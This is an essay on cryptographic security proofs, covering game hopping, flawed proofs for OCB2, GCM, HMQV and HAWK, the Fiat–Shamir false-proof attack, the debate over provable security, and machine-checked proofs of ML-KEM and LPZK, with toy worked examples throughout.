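Shoup warned that game-hopping does not apply to every security proof, and that it only organises an argument whose ideas must come from elsewhere. In the triple encryption proof, the hops lead to a question about how many paths q queries can form. Answering it took ordinary counting, which editing code could not replace.

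Game hops also fit poorly with reductions that run the adversary more than once, because a hop compares the adversary's chances of winning a single run of each of two successive games. Goldwasser and Micali's amplification runs the adversary millions of times, and the repaired proof for RSA-OAEP runs it twice. An author can use hops to reach the point where such a reduction begins, but the reduction itself needs a separate analysis. The same is true of proofs, common for signature schemes, that stop the adversary partway, return it to an earlier state and continue with different random choices.

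Large protocols cause a different difficulty, mostly bookkeeping. *Hybrid encryption*, for example, uses a public-key method to send a random key and a symmetric cipher to encrypt the message under that key. A proof replaces the key with another random one and then relies on the security of the cipher. In the second step, the reduction attacks the cipher and must imitate the rest of the game, including the public-key part. For a protocol with many parties and keys, the author must write out a long imitation for each hop and argue that it matches the game exactly.

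*State Separation for Code-Based Game-Playing Proofs* (Brzuska, Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way to shorten this work. It splits a game into *packages*, each of which has its own variables and can use the others only by calling their procedures. In hybrid encryption, one package handles the public-key part and another the cipher. Each component has a real package and an ideal one. The ideal package for a cipher, for example, might encrypt a meaningless string instead of the message. To make a hop, the author swaps the real package for the ideal one, and all the remaining packages form the reduction. Because no package can read another's variables, the author can move the boundary between the game and the reduction without writing a new imitation and checking it line by line.

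State separation covers only the hops in which the reduction imitates the game perfectly. Brzuska and colleagues leave failure events to the older technique, so anyone using their method must still check that a flag in one game means the same thing in the next.

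## Accepted schemes that failed: OCB2, Fiat–Shamir and HAWK

The errors in the triple encryption proof did little harm, because Gaži and Maurer could restore the theorem almost unchanged. Other schemes with accepted proofs have fared worse. An error in the proof for OCB2, an encryption standard, hid a flaw that allowed practical attacks. The Fiat–Shamir method, which lets a computer prove the result of a calculation, has a correct proof in the random oracle model, but in 2025 three researchers used it to prove false statements with a real hash function in place of the oracle. The reduction for HAWK, a signature scheme, is also still valid, but its designers withdrew the scheme in July 2026 after an AI model helped to find a much faster way to recover its secret keys.

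### OCB2: a theorem applied outside its conditions

Rogaway published OCB2, a method of authenticated encryption with associated data, in 2004. It needs about one block cipher call per message block, roughly half the work of encrypting and then computing a separate MAC. ISO adopted it as a standard in 2009.

OCB2 protects the cipher's inputs and outputs with masks. The sender encrypts the nonce to get a secret number L and doubles it again for each block to get that block's mask. For every block except the last, the sender XORs the mask into the block before the cipher call and into the output afterwards. For the last block and the tag, the sender XORs the mask only into the input.

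The proof for OCB2 relied on a theorem of Rogaway's that covers both kinds of masking, provided nobody uses the same mask in both ways. This condition holds if the adversary only asks for encryptions, because nonces never repeat and so each mask has one use. But an adversary can also submit its own ciphertext under an old nonce, and can make it shorter than the original. A block that the sender masked twice then becomes the last block, which the receiver masks once.

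The three-bit cipher from the CBC-MAC example is enough to show the damage. Only four of its values matter here. It turns 0 into 5, 1 into 3, 4 into 6 and 5 into 2.

To double a number, shift its bits one place to the left and, if a 1 drops off the front, XOR the result with 3. The nonce 1 gives L = 3, and repeated doubling gives the masks 6, 7 and 5. The sender encrypts the message (3, 1) as follows:

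1. The first block is 3. XOR with the mask 6 gives 5, the cipher turns 5 into 2, and XOR with 6 gives 4.
2. The second block is the last, so the sender encrypts its length, 3 bits, instead of its content. 3 XOR 7 is 4, which the cipher turns into 6. XORing this with the message block 1 gives 7.
3. For the tag, the sender XORs the two message blocks and gets 2. The tag mask is the last block's mask XORed with the next one, 7 XOR 5 = 2. This gives 0, which the cipher turns into 5.

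The ciphertext is (4, 7) with the tag 5. The adversary, who knows the message, then submits the single block 7 with the tag 6. This new block is the first ciphertext block XORed with 3, and the new tag is the second message block XORed with the second ciphertext block.

The receiver treats the single block as the last one. It computes 3 XOR 6 = 5, which the cipher turns into 2, and decrypts the block to 7 XOR 2 = 5. The tag mask for a one-block message is 6 XOR 7 = 1, and 5 XOR 1 = 4, which the cipher turns into 6. The tag matches, so the receiver accepts a message that the sender never sent.

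The forgery works with any key, as long as the first message block equals the encoded length of a full block. The receiver's cipher inputs, 5 and 4, are the two the sender used for the message blocks, and the adversary already knows the output for 4. An adversary who also sees the decrypted message, 5, can XOR it with 3 to get the mask, 6, and then compute L from the mask.

Inoue and Minematsu (2018), in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, forged messages after a single encryption request and confirmed the attack on OCB2's reference code. With more requests they could forge almost any message. Two weeks later Bertram Poettering broke OCB2's privacy as well, and within days Iwata (2018), in *Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2*, showed how to recover whole messages. The privacy attacks need an adversary who can submit ciphertexts, so the theorem about passive eavesdroppers still holds.

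Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019) recount in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* that two of them were rereading the proofs for educational purposes and hoping to improve them when they found what looked like a tiny flaw. They tried several times to fix it, because they believed the design was sound. OCB2 had gone unbroken for fourteen years. Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying", though he added that Rogaway had recommended the successor, OCB3, for years. The attacks do not work on OCB3 or on the original OCB.

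ISO began to remove OCB2 from its standard. The scheme can be repaired simply by masking the last block's output too, and Inoue and colleagues proved the repaired version secure. As with OAEP, the error came from combining two results that did not fit together. This time the combination was written out in the proof, and a referee could have found the mistake by asking whether a decryption request can violate the theorem's condition.

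### Fiat–Shamir: a correct proof about a hash function that does not exist

An interactive proof lets a weak computer, the *verifier*, check the result of a long program run by a powerful one, the *prover*. The verifier asks random questions that a prover with a false result can almost never answer correctly. Both must be online for this exchange. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed a way to remove the interaction. The prover hashes everything it has sent so far and uses the hash as the verifier's next question. Anyone can check the result later by recomputing the hashes. Blockchain companies use these proofs to avoid having every participant repeat every calculation.

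Suppose the program's output is a pair of numbers modulo 101, and the prover claims that it is (0, 0). The verifier picks a random number r and checks whether the first number of the true output plus r times the second is 0. The rest of the protocol lets it check this sum without running the program. If the true output is (64, 1), the sum is 0 only for r = 37, because 64 + 37 = 101, so the verifier accepts the false claim with probability 1 in 101. Real systems use much larger numbers, which makes this probability around 2^-100 or less.

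In the random oracle model, hashing preserves this protection. A cheating prover can change its messages and hash again to look for a favorable r, but each new input gives an independent random r. If each attempt succeeds with probability 2^-120, the probability that any of 2^60 attempts succeeds is at most 2^-60.

A real hash function, however, has code, and the program whose output is being proved can include that code. The program can then compute, as it runs, the r that the verifier will use, and output a pair that makes the sum 0 for that r, such as (64, 1) when r is 37. The prover runs the program honestly, claims that the output was (0, 0), and passes every check. The random oracle theorem does not cover this program, because a random oracle has no code for a program to include.

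*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) describes an attack on a standard protocol that people already used. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained the result on his blog, *Cryptography Engineering* (2025). Cryptographers had known since the work of Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi in the 1990s that some schemes are secure with a random oracle and insecure with every real hash function, but those earlier schemes were built to fail. Koblitz and Menezes argued that decades of research had produced no convincing evidence against the random oracle model, since the known failures broke obvious rules of good design.

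Only the program was contrived, but its behaviour need not be unusual. For any program and any desired output, the researchers could write another program that computes the same function and has an accepted proof that it produces the desired output, even when it doesn't. A user could not detect this by testing the program and would have to read its code.

Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* described the affected situations as still highly contrived and predicted no real-world break. That assessment is reasonable when a company proves statements about its own fixed program, but much less reassuring for a service that accepts programs from strangers, because the attacker can then choose the program. Cryptographers usually let the adversary make contrived choices anyway. In the forgery game for CBC-MAC, for example, the adversary wins by producing a valid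 tag even if the message is meaningless.

Other idealisations have a worse record in deployed products than the random oracle model. Koblitz and Menezes give the example of Bluetooth pairing, in which two devices agree on a key and their owner compares a six-digit number on both screens. In his 2009 proof for it, Yehuda Lindell treated the points that the devices exchange as elements of an abstract group, so in his model the number depended on the whole point. Real devices send points with two coordinates, x and y, and compute the number from x alone. In 2018 Biham and Neumann used this to alter the y-coordinates in transit without changing the number. One time in four, both devices ended up with the key 0, and the attack worked against every implementation of the time.

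### HAWK: what the reduction assumed

A large enough quantum computer would break RSA, so the American standards agency NIST has been looking for signature schemes that would survive one. HAWK was a candidate that used a *lattice*, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. It started from a highly structured lattice and hid the structure with a secret transformation, according to Leiden University (2026), where some of HAWK's designers and later attackers worked.

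In two dimensions, the structured lattice is the ordinary square grid. Suppose the secret key is the pair of vectors (2, 1) and (1, 1), which can be added and subtracted to reach every grid point. The public key contains only their squared lengths, 5 and 2, and their inner product, 3. Anyone can use these to compute the squared length of x copies of the first vector plus y copies of the second, which is 5x² + 6xy + 2y². This equals 1 when x = 1 and y = −1, and when x = 1 and y = −2. These two combinations are unit vectors along the grid's axes, and anyone who finds them has a working secret key. This takes a minute on paper in two dimensions, but finding the shortest vectors is extremely slow in the 1,024 dimensions of HAWK-512, the smaller of HAWK's two main versions.

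HAWK's designers based their reduction on the assumed hardness of a new problem, the *one more shortest vector problem*, rather than on this key-recovery problem. The adversary receives as many short vectors as it likes and must produce another that is not a trivial variation on them. Flipping a vector's signs, for example, is trivial because it leaves the length unchanged. The theorem was that anyone who forges HAWK signatures can solve this problem.

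Listing the trivial variations correctly proved difficult. In 2024 Luo and colleagues found a *symmetry* of the lattice, a transformation that maps the lattice onto itself, that anyone could compute from the public key. Applying it to a vector from the game produced a new vector of the same length, which won the game immediately. HAWK's designers added the symmetry to the list of trivial variations and kept the rest of the assumption.

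In *HAWK* (2025), van Gent and Pulles then asked whether there might be more symmetries, and proved that anyone who has one more can recover the secret key by searching a lattice with half as many dimensions. In the square grid, for example, a reflection that leaves one axis in place reduces the search from a plane to a line. Van Gent and Pulles took their result as evidence that such symmetries are hard to find, but added that key recovery might also be easier than people assumed. NIST had similar reservations when it moved HAWK into the third round in May 2026. It named a fuller understanding of HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" as a main challenge, in a statement quoted in pqc-forum's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026).

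### HAWK: what the attack changed

Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model made by Anthropic, found a way to get the missing symmetry. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), this took about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs. The researcher who worked with the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Human experts had been reviewing HAWK for two years by then.

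*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, by Straznickas and Weis, also presents its attack as a reduction. They use the public key to construct a second lattice, with half as many dimensions as the original, in which the symmetry the attacker needs is one of the shortest vectors. Finding that vector breaks HAWK. For HAWK-512, the search takes place in 257 dimensions, while the designers had expected an attacker to need 452.

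| | Designers' estimate | Cost by the new theorem | Cost by the designers' own way of estimating |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | at most 2^108 | about 2^81 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | at most 2^182 | about 2^147 |

The costs are in logical operations. News reports said that the attack halved HAWK's key strength, which agrees with the last column. The proven figures are higher because they assume many more searches than an attacker would probably need. By either measure, the two versions of HAWK missed their targets, which were the costs of searching for an AES-128 key and an AES-256 key. NIST puts these at about 2^143 and 2^272 operations. Nobody can run the attack on either version, but Straznickas and Weis recovered keys for HAWK-256, a smaller version that the designers had published as a challenge, in a few hours on one server.

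HAWK's reduction is still correct, and its assumption still holds in a sense, because the attack takes exponential time and the one-more problem remains infeasible for large enough keys. The designers did not have to extend their list of trivial variations again, because the new symmetry takes a long search to find, unlike the one from 2024. But the attack showed that they had overestimated how hard the problem is at a given size.

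The theorem had never supported that estimate. Van Gent and Pulles explain that at HAWK's actual sizes the reduction produces a one-more problem that is trivial to solve, so it gives no guarantee. The designers had chosen the sizes by looking at the best known attacks, and treated the reduction as evidence that the design was sound in principle. A reader who saw only that HAWK had a security proof could not have known that the proof gave no guarantee at those sizes. The triple encryption bound is more useful to such a reader because it gives a number for the actual key length.

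The designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK the day after the result was published. According to The Hacker News (2026), they withdrew it because doubling the sizes or changing the lattice would restore security but make HAWK uncompetitive. Its main attractions had been speed and small keys. Some candidates in NIST's competitions have fared worse. For example, attackers completely broke SIKE in an hour on a laptop.

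The attack was also easy to check. As Cryptography Engineering (2026) pointed out, anyone can run the code and see whether the recovered key signs messages. Anthropic's second result, a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, still takes far too long to run, and two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. Nobody can test a security proof by running it either, so somebody has to find any error by reading, unless an attack happens to expose it.

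### Ten flawed proofs

Koblitz and Menezes compiled a table of ten flawed proofs, all about schemes of practical importance. They count seven as papers from Crypto and Eurocrypt, the field's most prestigious conferences, but their table gives those conferences for only six. The seventh is presumably Boneh and Franklin's paper on identity-based encryption, which first appeared at Crypto in 2001. The errors took two to eleven years to come to light.

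They distinguish four things that can happen next. Somebody repairs the proof, somebody proves a weaker result, an informal argument has to replace the proof, or an attack shows that the claim was false. Their table does not sort its entries this way, but later papers make it possible:

| Scheme or claim | Faulty proof | Correction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity-based encryption | 2003 | 2005 | Repaired, with the same scheme and assumption |
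| Triple encryption | 2006 | 2009 | Repaired, with nearly the same bound |
| OAEP | 1994 | 2001 | Weakened: secure with RSA, but not for every trapdoor permutation |
| GCM | 2004 | 2012 | Weakened: larger bound |
| CBC-MAC and EMAC | 2005–06 | 2016 | EMAC repaired, CBC-MAC weakened |
| Building an ideal cipher from a random oracle | 2008 | 2011 | Weakened: 14 rounds instead of 6, and a very loose bound |
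| HMQV key agreement | 2005 | 2007 | Some versions broken |
| XLS, for messages of awkward length | 2007 | 2014 | Broken and withdrawn |
| XCB, for disk encryption | 2007 | 2015 | Broken unless messages fill whole blocks |
| Limit on proofs for RSA signatures | 2002 | 2012 | Claim too pessimistic |

The last entry is unusual because the error made a scheme look worse than it was. Jean-Sébastien Coron had argued that no reduction for a common kind of RSA signature could avoid a certain security loss. Kakvi and Kiltz found that his argument does not apply to RSA as people use it, and gave a tighter proof under a stronger assumption.

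GCM is probably the most widely used of the ten, since it encrypts much of the traffic on the web. It combines counter mode with a tag, and the starting counter for each message depends on the nonce. The sender uses a 96-bit nonce directly but hashes a nonce of any other length. With hashed nonces, the counters of two messages can overlap by accident, and an eavesdropper who notices an overlap learns the XOR of a piece of each message. In 2012, Iwata, Ohashi and Minematsu showed that McGrew and Viega's proof included a false lemma about how rarely this happens.

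The corrected bound on the probability of an overlap is about 2^22, or four million, times higher. If the old theorem gave a limit of 2^-60, the new one gave 2^-38. Later work reduced the factor to 32. The correction doesn't affect 96-bit nonces, which TLS uses, because they are not hashed. No users had to change anything, but anyone relying on the published figure for other nonces had less proven security than they thought.

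Of these schemes, HMQV is the strongest evidence that a flawed proof can be worse than none. It is a variant of the key-agreement protocol MQV, which requires each party to check that the other's public key is valid. MQV's designers had added this check to stop a known attack. Hugo Krawczyk left it out of HMQV to make the protocol faster, since his proof did not seem to need it. The proof had errors, and the old attack worked again on some versions of HMQV.

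### The argument over what proofs are worth

Koblitz and Menezes think the word "proof" does harm. Most people take a proved theorem as settled and do not expect to read the proof. A security proof depends on its model and assumptions, but people who deploy a scheme may hear only that it is proven secure, and researchers may see little point in studying it further. Koblitz and Menezes would rather call a security proof an argument, because people expect to be able to question an argument. They also blame publishing habits, since proofs often end up in appendices that conference reviewers need not read.

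Inoue and Minematsu write that people widely believed OCB2 to be secure because of its proofs. But the error in OCB2 also came to light because there was a proof to reread. Without one, attackers would have had no flawed step to find and would have had to start from scratch.

Koblitz and Menezes's criticism was already controversial in its first version. In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, Goldreich (2006) called their claims "utterly wrong" and their position reactionary. He also made the serious argument that cryptography differs from most engineering. Most engineers can roughly predict the conditions their product will meet, but a cryptographer faces an opponent who acts after the design is finished and deliberately looks for conditions the designer did not expect. The designer's intuition is therefore a poor guide to what the adversary will do. A rigorous proof holds for every adversary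 within the definition, including those nobody has imagined.

Many newcomers object that if a proof has to assume something anyway, one might as well assume that the scheme is secure. Goldreich answered that people can judge some assumptions better than others. For example, zero-knowledge proofs convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. When the idea was new, researchers doubted whether any hard problem had such a proof. They became convinced because somebody derived such proofs from the existence of functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, a much simpler and more familiar idea.

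HAWK's history supports him. The one-more problem resembles the forgery game it was supposed to justify, since in both the adversary collects examples and must produce a new one. HAWK's designers had to amend the problem within a few years. Other assumptions of this type have done worse. Koblitz and Menezes's collection of broken assumptions includes a "one-more" problem from 2020 that attackers solved efficiently in 2021. Koblitz and Menezes also distrust complicated new assumptions, so the two sides are closer than their tone suggests. They add that cryptographers often adopt such assumptions to avoid random oracles, which Koblitz and Menezes consider safer. The 2025 attack weakens the claim that random oracles are safer, at least for proofs about programs.

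Both sides also object to the phrase "provable security." Koblitz and Menezes say it promises too much, while Goldreich says it adds nothing, since a scientist should either establish that a scheme is secure or call its security a conjecture.

By 2019 Koblitz and Menezes acknowledged that proofs "enforce a kind of discipline on authors", rule out whole classes of attack, and can improve a design, because an obstacle in the proof may point to a weakness in the scheme. They still insisted that cryptographers cannot call proofs essential and then dismiss the error when one turns out to be wrong. That seems fair, and it does not conflict with Goldreich's argument that a rigorous inference covers every adversary. His argument is about valid proofs, so it offers no assurance to users of OCB2, whose proof was invalid.

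### What ten cases can show

The table shows that prestigious conferences and eminent authors do not guarantee a correct proof, and that errors can survive for a decade in schemes people use. A scheme can still be secure when its proof contains an error. Three of the ten schemes had versions that attackers could break.

The list of ten flawed proofs does not show how often proofs are wrong, because Koblitz and Menezes picked notable errors and did not count the proofs of similar importance in which nobody has found any. If there were 50 proofs of that importance, including the ten, then one in five was wrong. If there were 1,000, it was one in a hundred. Their longer list, with 35 further entries, has the same limitation. Cryptographers posted 1,251 papers to their main preprint archive in 2018 alone.

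The three broken schemes in ten are no better as an estimate. Attacks attract attention, so a table of notable errors will tend to include too many broken schemes. But some proofs have errors that nobody has found, and some of those errors may hide attacks, as OCB2's did until 2018. The table also has no comparison with schemes that had no proof, so it cannot settle whether proofs make schemes safer, which is what Goldreich and his opponents disagree about.

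Counting how often published proofs fail requires a list of schemes drawn up before anyone knew which proofs would fail. The ISO standard that included OCB2 is a small example, with six authenticated encryption schemes (Minematsu, 2018, *An Analysis of Parallelizable Authenticated Encryption*). GCM was another of the six, so at least two had a published proof with a serious error, and one of those was insecure. Six schemes are far too few to estimate a general rate, but the committee had chosen them carefully, and for several years nobody knew that either proof was wrong.

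## Machine-checked proofs: from Halevi's 2005 proposal to the post-quantum standards

The errors in the OCB2 and triple encryption proofs were slips in routine steps. In June 2005, when both proofs were still new, Shai Halevi of IBM proposed leaving such steps to a computer. He wrote that cryptographers "generate more proofs than we carefully verify". Barthe, Grégoire and colleagues later opened their talk on *Computer-aided security proofs for the working cryptographer* (2011) with this line.

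Halevi (2005), in *A plausible approach to computer-aided cryptographic proofs*, separated the creative part of a proof from the mundane part. People would still choose the games and find the reductions, and a tool would check that two pieces of code give the variables they share the same probability distribution. No program can decide this for every pair of programs, but neighbouring games usually differ in only a line or two. Halevi expected the analysis that compilers already do to be enough for most steps between games. For example, a compiler can delete a variable that no later line uses, or swap two lines that share no variables.

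A tool like this would not have worked ten years earlier, because authors described their games in English. Bellare and Rogaway wrote theirs as programs, which a computer can compare line by line.

### Who finds the steps

Bruno Blanchet's tool CryptoVerif appeared a few months after Halevi's proposal and was more ambitious. *A Computationally Sound Mechanized Prover for Security Protocols* (Blanchet, 2005) describes how the tool produces the sequence of games itself. The user supplies the protocol and the assumptions about its components, for instance that nobody can forge the MAC. CryptoVerif applies each assumption as a rewriting rule, simplifies the result, and repeats until the secret no longer affects anything the adversary receives. If the search gets stuck, the user can dictate the next step. The games are written in a process calculus, a notation for many programs that run at once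 and exchange messages, so the tool suits protocols in which one server talks to thousands of clients.

CertiCrypt, which Barthe, Grégoire and Zanella-Béguelin presented in 2009, requires the user to supply all the games. It runs inside Coq, a *proof assistant*, which is a program for writing mathematical arguments in a formal language. A small core program, the *kernel*, checks every inference, so a reader who trusts the kernel and the definitions needn't read the proof. Writing such a proof takes a great deal of work. In 2011 the same three researchers and Yassine Lakhnech finished a CertiCrypt proof that OAEP withstands adaptive chosen-ciphertext attacks, assuming that even s is hard to find from the ciphertext. They also corrected minor errors that remained in the published proofs seventeen years after Bellare and Rogaway's paper.

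EasyCrypt, the subject of the 2011 talk, is easier to use. The user still writes the games, but automatic solvers handle most of the small logical steps, so users must trust more software than Coq's kernel. By the time Barthe, Crespo and colleagues published *Computer-Aided Cryptographic Proofs*, researchers had used EasyCrypt on public-key encryption, signatures, hash functions and ways of encrypting long messages with a block cipher.

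ProofFrog, released in 2025, is closer to what Halevi proposed. To check a hop, it rewrites both games into a standard form and compares the results, so a proof in ProofFrog looks much like one on paper. It can confirm a hop only if its rules bring both games to the same form.

### One game hop in EasyCrypt's terms

Suppose a sender encrypts a message block m by picking a random block r, applying a block cipher to r, and XORing the result with m. The ciphertext consists of r and the masked block. The author has already replaced the cipher with a random function, which the game fills in one entry at a time in a table T. The next hop gives every message a fresh mask:

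| Line | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick r at random. | Pick r at random. |
| 2 | If T has an entry for r, set *bad*. Otherwise pick y at random and store it as T[r]. | If T has an entry for r, set *bad*. In either case pick y at random and store it as T[r]. |
| 3 | Return r and T[r] XOR m. | Return r and T[r] XOR m. |

On paper, an author would write that the games are identical unless some r repeats. In EasyCrypt, the user has to state a relation between the memories of the two programs. Here the relation is that *bad* has the same value in both games and the tables are identical while *bad* is false. EasyCrypt must then establish that if the two games start in related states and receive the same m, they end in related states and, unless *bad* is true, return the same answer.

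The user also says how to pair the random choices, in this hop by matching each r and y in Game 1 with the same value in Game 2. If T has no entry for r, both games store the same y and return the same answer. If it has one, both set *bad*, and nothing later resets it. EasyCrypt also requires a proof that the adversary always halts, a condition few written proofs mention, because a run that never ends has no result to compare.

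The last step is to bound the probability of *bad*. The user supplies the fact that the table has at most i − 1 entries when the i-th message arrives, and EasyCrypt adds up the probabilities for each message. For three messages and three-bit blocks, the bound is 0/8 + 1/8 + 2/8, or 37.5%, compared with an exact probability of 34.4%.

The next hop leads to Game 3, which returns r and y, so its answers do not depend on the message m. Pairing equal values of y would give different answers in the two games, so the user pairs each y in Game 2 with y XOR m in Game 3. If m is 5 and Game 2 picks 3, it returns 3 XOR 5 = 6, and Game 3 picks 6 and returns it. EasyCrypt checks that the pairing is one-to-one, which holds because XORing with m twice gives back the original number.

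The flag error in the triple encryption proof could not have passed this procedure, because the user would have had to state that the two flags always agree, and Gaži and Maurer's three queries are a counterexample.

### ML-KEM: equations with small errors

In August 2024 NIST published ML-KEM, a key encapsulation standard that should resist attacks by quantum computers. It derives from a competition entry called Kyber, and its security depends on the difficulty of solving linear equations with small errors added.

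A toy version works modulo 97. The receiver publishes 35 and t = 35 × 2 + 1 = 71, where 2 is the secret key and 1 is a small error. To send the bit 1, the sender picks three small numbers, say 1, −1 and 1, and computes

- u = 35 × 1 − 1 = 34
- v = 71 × 1 + 1 + 48 = 120, which leaves 23.

The 48 is half of 97, rounded down, and the sender leaves it out when the bit is 0. The receiver computes 23 − 2 × 34 = −45, which is 52 modulo 97. This is close to 48, so the bit is 1. The extra 4 comes from the small errors. If they had added up to more than about 24, the receiver would have read the wrong bit. ML-KEM uses a modulus of 3,329 and replaces the single numbers with polynomials that have 256 coefficients.

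Decryption can therefore fail even when nobody interferes. PQShield (2026) evaluated ML-KEM for Japan's Cryptrec programme. It gives failure rates between 2^-139 and 2^-174, depending on the version, and considers them safe in operation.

This base scheme is secure only against eavesdroppers. ML-KEM adds a construction by Fujisaki and Okamoto, two of the four who repaired the OAEP proof. The sender picks a random message and hashes it to get both the shared key and the small numbers for the encryption. The receiver decrypts, repeats the hash, encrypts again and compares the result with the received ciphertext. If they differ, the receiver uses an unrelated random-looking key. Anyone who submits a valid ciphertext must almost certainly have hashed its message, so a reduction can answer decryption queries from its list of hash queries. Bellare and Rogaway had the same idea for OAEP's zeros,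 but it works here because the hash fixes the whole ciphertext.

Decryption failures complicate this proof. When an honest ciphertext decrypts wrongly, the receiver rejects it, but the reduction returns the real key from its list. An adversary who finds such a ciphertext can detect the difference, and can search for one by hashing many messages. The bound therefore includes the failure rate times the number of hash queries, which is 2^-75 for a rate of 2^-139 and 2^64 queries.

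### What the 2024 proof covers

In *Formally Verifying Kyber*, Almeida, Arranz Olmos and colleagues (2024) checked the whole argument in EasyCrypt, first for the base scheme. One hop replaces t with a random value and another does the same for u and v, after which v hides the message completely. An adversary who noticed either change could solve the equations with errors. The team then verified Fujisaki and Okamoto's construction, following the published proof closely but not exactly, and combined the two parts into one explicit bound for ML-KEM.

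They also verified two programs written in Jasmin, a language close to machine code. The programs compute what the specification prescribes, and their running time does not depend on secret data, which helps protect against timing attacks such as James Manger's on RSA-OAEP. The theorem about the scheme and the theorem about the code use the same specification.

The security proof uses the ordinary random oracle model, in which the adversary submits one hash input at a time. An attacker with a quantum computer could evaluate the hash function on many inputs in superposition. ML-KEM was designed to resist such attackers, but this machine-checked theorem does not cover them.

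The weak point of the earlier written proof was the failure rate. ML-KEM rounds u and v to shorten its ciphertexts, which adds another error, and Kyber's designers calculated the failure rate as if u and v were perfectly random before the rounding. A cryptographer would normally justify this by a hop, since nobody can tell u and v from random numbers. But the reduction for that hop first has to replace the public key with random numbers, which leaves no secret key to check whether decryption fails. Katharina Kreuzer, who formalised the base scheme in the proof assistant Isabelle, found several gaps in the written proof and could fill all of them except the one in the failure-rate calculation. Referees and competition reviewers had read that calculation for years.

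Barbosa, Kannwischer and colleagues (2025) have since turned to FrodoKEM, a more conservative relative of ML-KEM that ISO has approved for standardisation. They argue that schemes that so much will depend on deserve the highest assurance available.

A machine-checked library can still contain mistakes, and in February 2026 two companies argued in public about whether one did. CE Labs, which develops the verified library libcrux, had written that nobody had found a bug in its verified code. Symbolic Software (2026) replied by describing three bugs. One was in a correctness proof that the documentation described as complete. The other two were in the library's mathematical specification of ML-KEM, which the checker compares the code against. Symbolic Software had already reported other vulnerabilities in the library and was not a neutral observer. Still, one should expect bugs in a specification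 to survive checking, because the checker takes the specification as given.

### The protocol that leaked its secret

The clearest example concerns the zero-knowledge protocol Line-Point Zero-Knowledge (LPZK). The prover wants to show that it knows a secret, the *witness*, that makes a statement true. It hides each number of the witness in a straight line.

Suppose the witness is 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 101. A preparatory step gives the prover a line with a random slope, say 20x + 7, and gives the verifier one point on it, say x = 3, where the line's value is 67. The verifier cannot work out the witness, because every possible witness fits some line through that point. For example, 87x + 8 also equals 67 at x = 3. The prover cannot later switch from 7 to 8, because the new slope depends on the verifier's x, which the prover doesn't know. A guess succeeds about once in 100 tries, so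 real systems use far larger numbers. The prover can then show that hidden numbers multiply correctly by sending about two numbers per multiplication.

Dittmer, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting the Performance of High-Assurance Cryptography*, wrote this protocol in EasyCrypt, proved it sound (a false statement does not pass) and zero-knowledge, and extracted a running program from the formal text. They then made the program up to 3,000 times faster, matching an unverified implementation, and proved that each new version behaves exactly like the original. They also listed the software that users must trust, including EasyCrypt, the extraction tool, the OCaml compiler and some unverified libraries.

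Two years later, Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl (2025) showed in *Who Verifies the Verifiers?* that the verified program was insecure. Pereira had worked on the original paper too. The three found that the EasyCrypt soundness proof was wrong and constructed an attack that makes an honest verifier accept a false statement. The formal model of zero knowledge was also deficient and allowed a verifier to recover the witness. They also found a gap in the handwritten proof for the earlier variant that the EasyCrypt proof builds on. Depending on how one reads the protocol and the claim, this gap might let a malicious verifier learn the witness too.

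A checker can approve a protocol that leaks if the formal definition of security is wrong. Suppose the prover's message includes the slope, 20. The slope is random, so someone who sees only the message learns nothing about the witness. But the verifier also has the point (3, 67), and can compute the witness as 67 − 3 × 20 = 7. If an invented definition of zero knowledge, simpler than the real one, gives the adversary the message but omits the point, the protocol satisfies it, and EasyCrypt would correctly verify every step of the proof.

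The 2023 paper's list of trusted software did not mention the definitions. Because the paper proved that each faster version behaves like the original, a flaw in the original protocol would carry over into every version. Oechsner and colleagues advise both reviewers and users of tools like EasyCrypt to examine the models and assumptions.

### What it costs to have a proof checked

Most cryptographers don't use these tools, and the usual reason is the labour. Daniel Bernstein disputes this in *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (2025), the latest version of a report that Bernstein (2023) first announced in September 2023. He argues that authors can often afford to include a checked proof in the paper that first states the theorem, and supports this with dates from his own work:

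| Subject | Written proof | Checked proof | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a permutation from simple swaps | 4 pages | 2,150 lines in HOL Light | 2 weeks |
| Estimated cost of attacks on lattice schemes | 13 pages | 9,951 lines in HOL Light | 3.5 weeks |
| Number of steps in an algorithm for greatest common divisors | Short argument plus a large calculation | 3,711-line script that prints a HOL Light proof | 3.7 weeks |
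| Decoding Goppa codes, a type of error-correcting code | 5.5 pages | 3,632 lines in Lean, then 9,317 in HOL Light | 15 days, then 12 days |

Lean and HOL Light are proof assistants. Bernstein calls the large line counts "terribly misleading" because he produced many of the lines by copying and pasting or with scripts. The rest of the work on the four papers took about a year. For the three with a conventional written proof, the elapsed time was two to four days per page, including days he spent partly on other things. The standard estimate in 2008 was a week per textbook page.

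Bernstein's paper on Goppa codes, in the fourth row, also contained an error when he posted it in March 2022. That August, Hovav Shacham asked about a particular step, and a lemma turned out to be false. Bernstein found a longer proof of the theorem, checked it by hand, and a year later had it checked in both Lean and HOL Light. Writing the formal version first would have exposed the false lemma immediately.

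He also thinks machine-checked proofs would benefit referees. Referees delay papers while they check the proofs, or appear to, and a proof that has already been checked removes that reason for delay. He cites Nicolaas de Bruijn, a pioneer of proof checking, who wrote in 1991 that referees could then concentrate on whether a paper is "interesting and new".

Bernstein is cautious about generalising from his cases, which he compares to observing a single orangutan that treats its wound with a plant. Two of his other recent papers have no checked proofs, because he would first have to spend a few months per paper adding background theory to the library. A bigger problem for cryptographers is that none of the four theorems in the table is a security proof. They concern permutations, formulas, an algorithm and codes, and involve no adversary that chooses its queries as it goes along.

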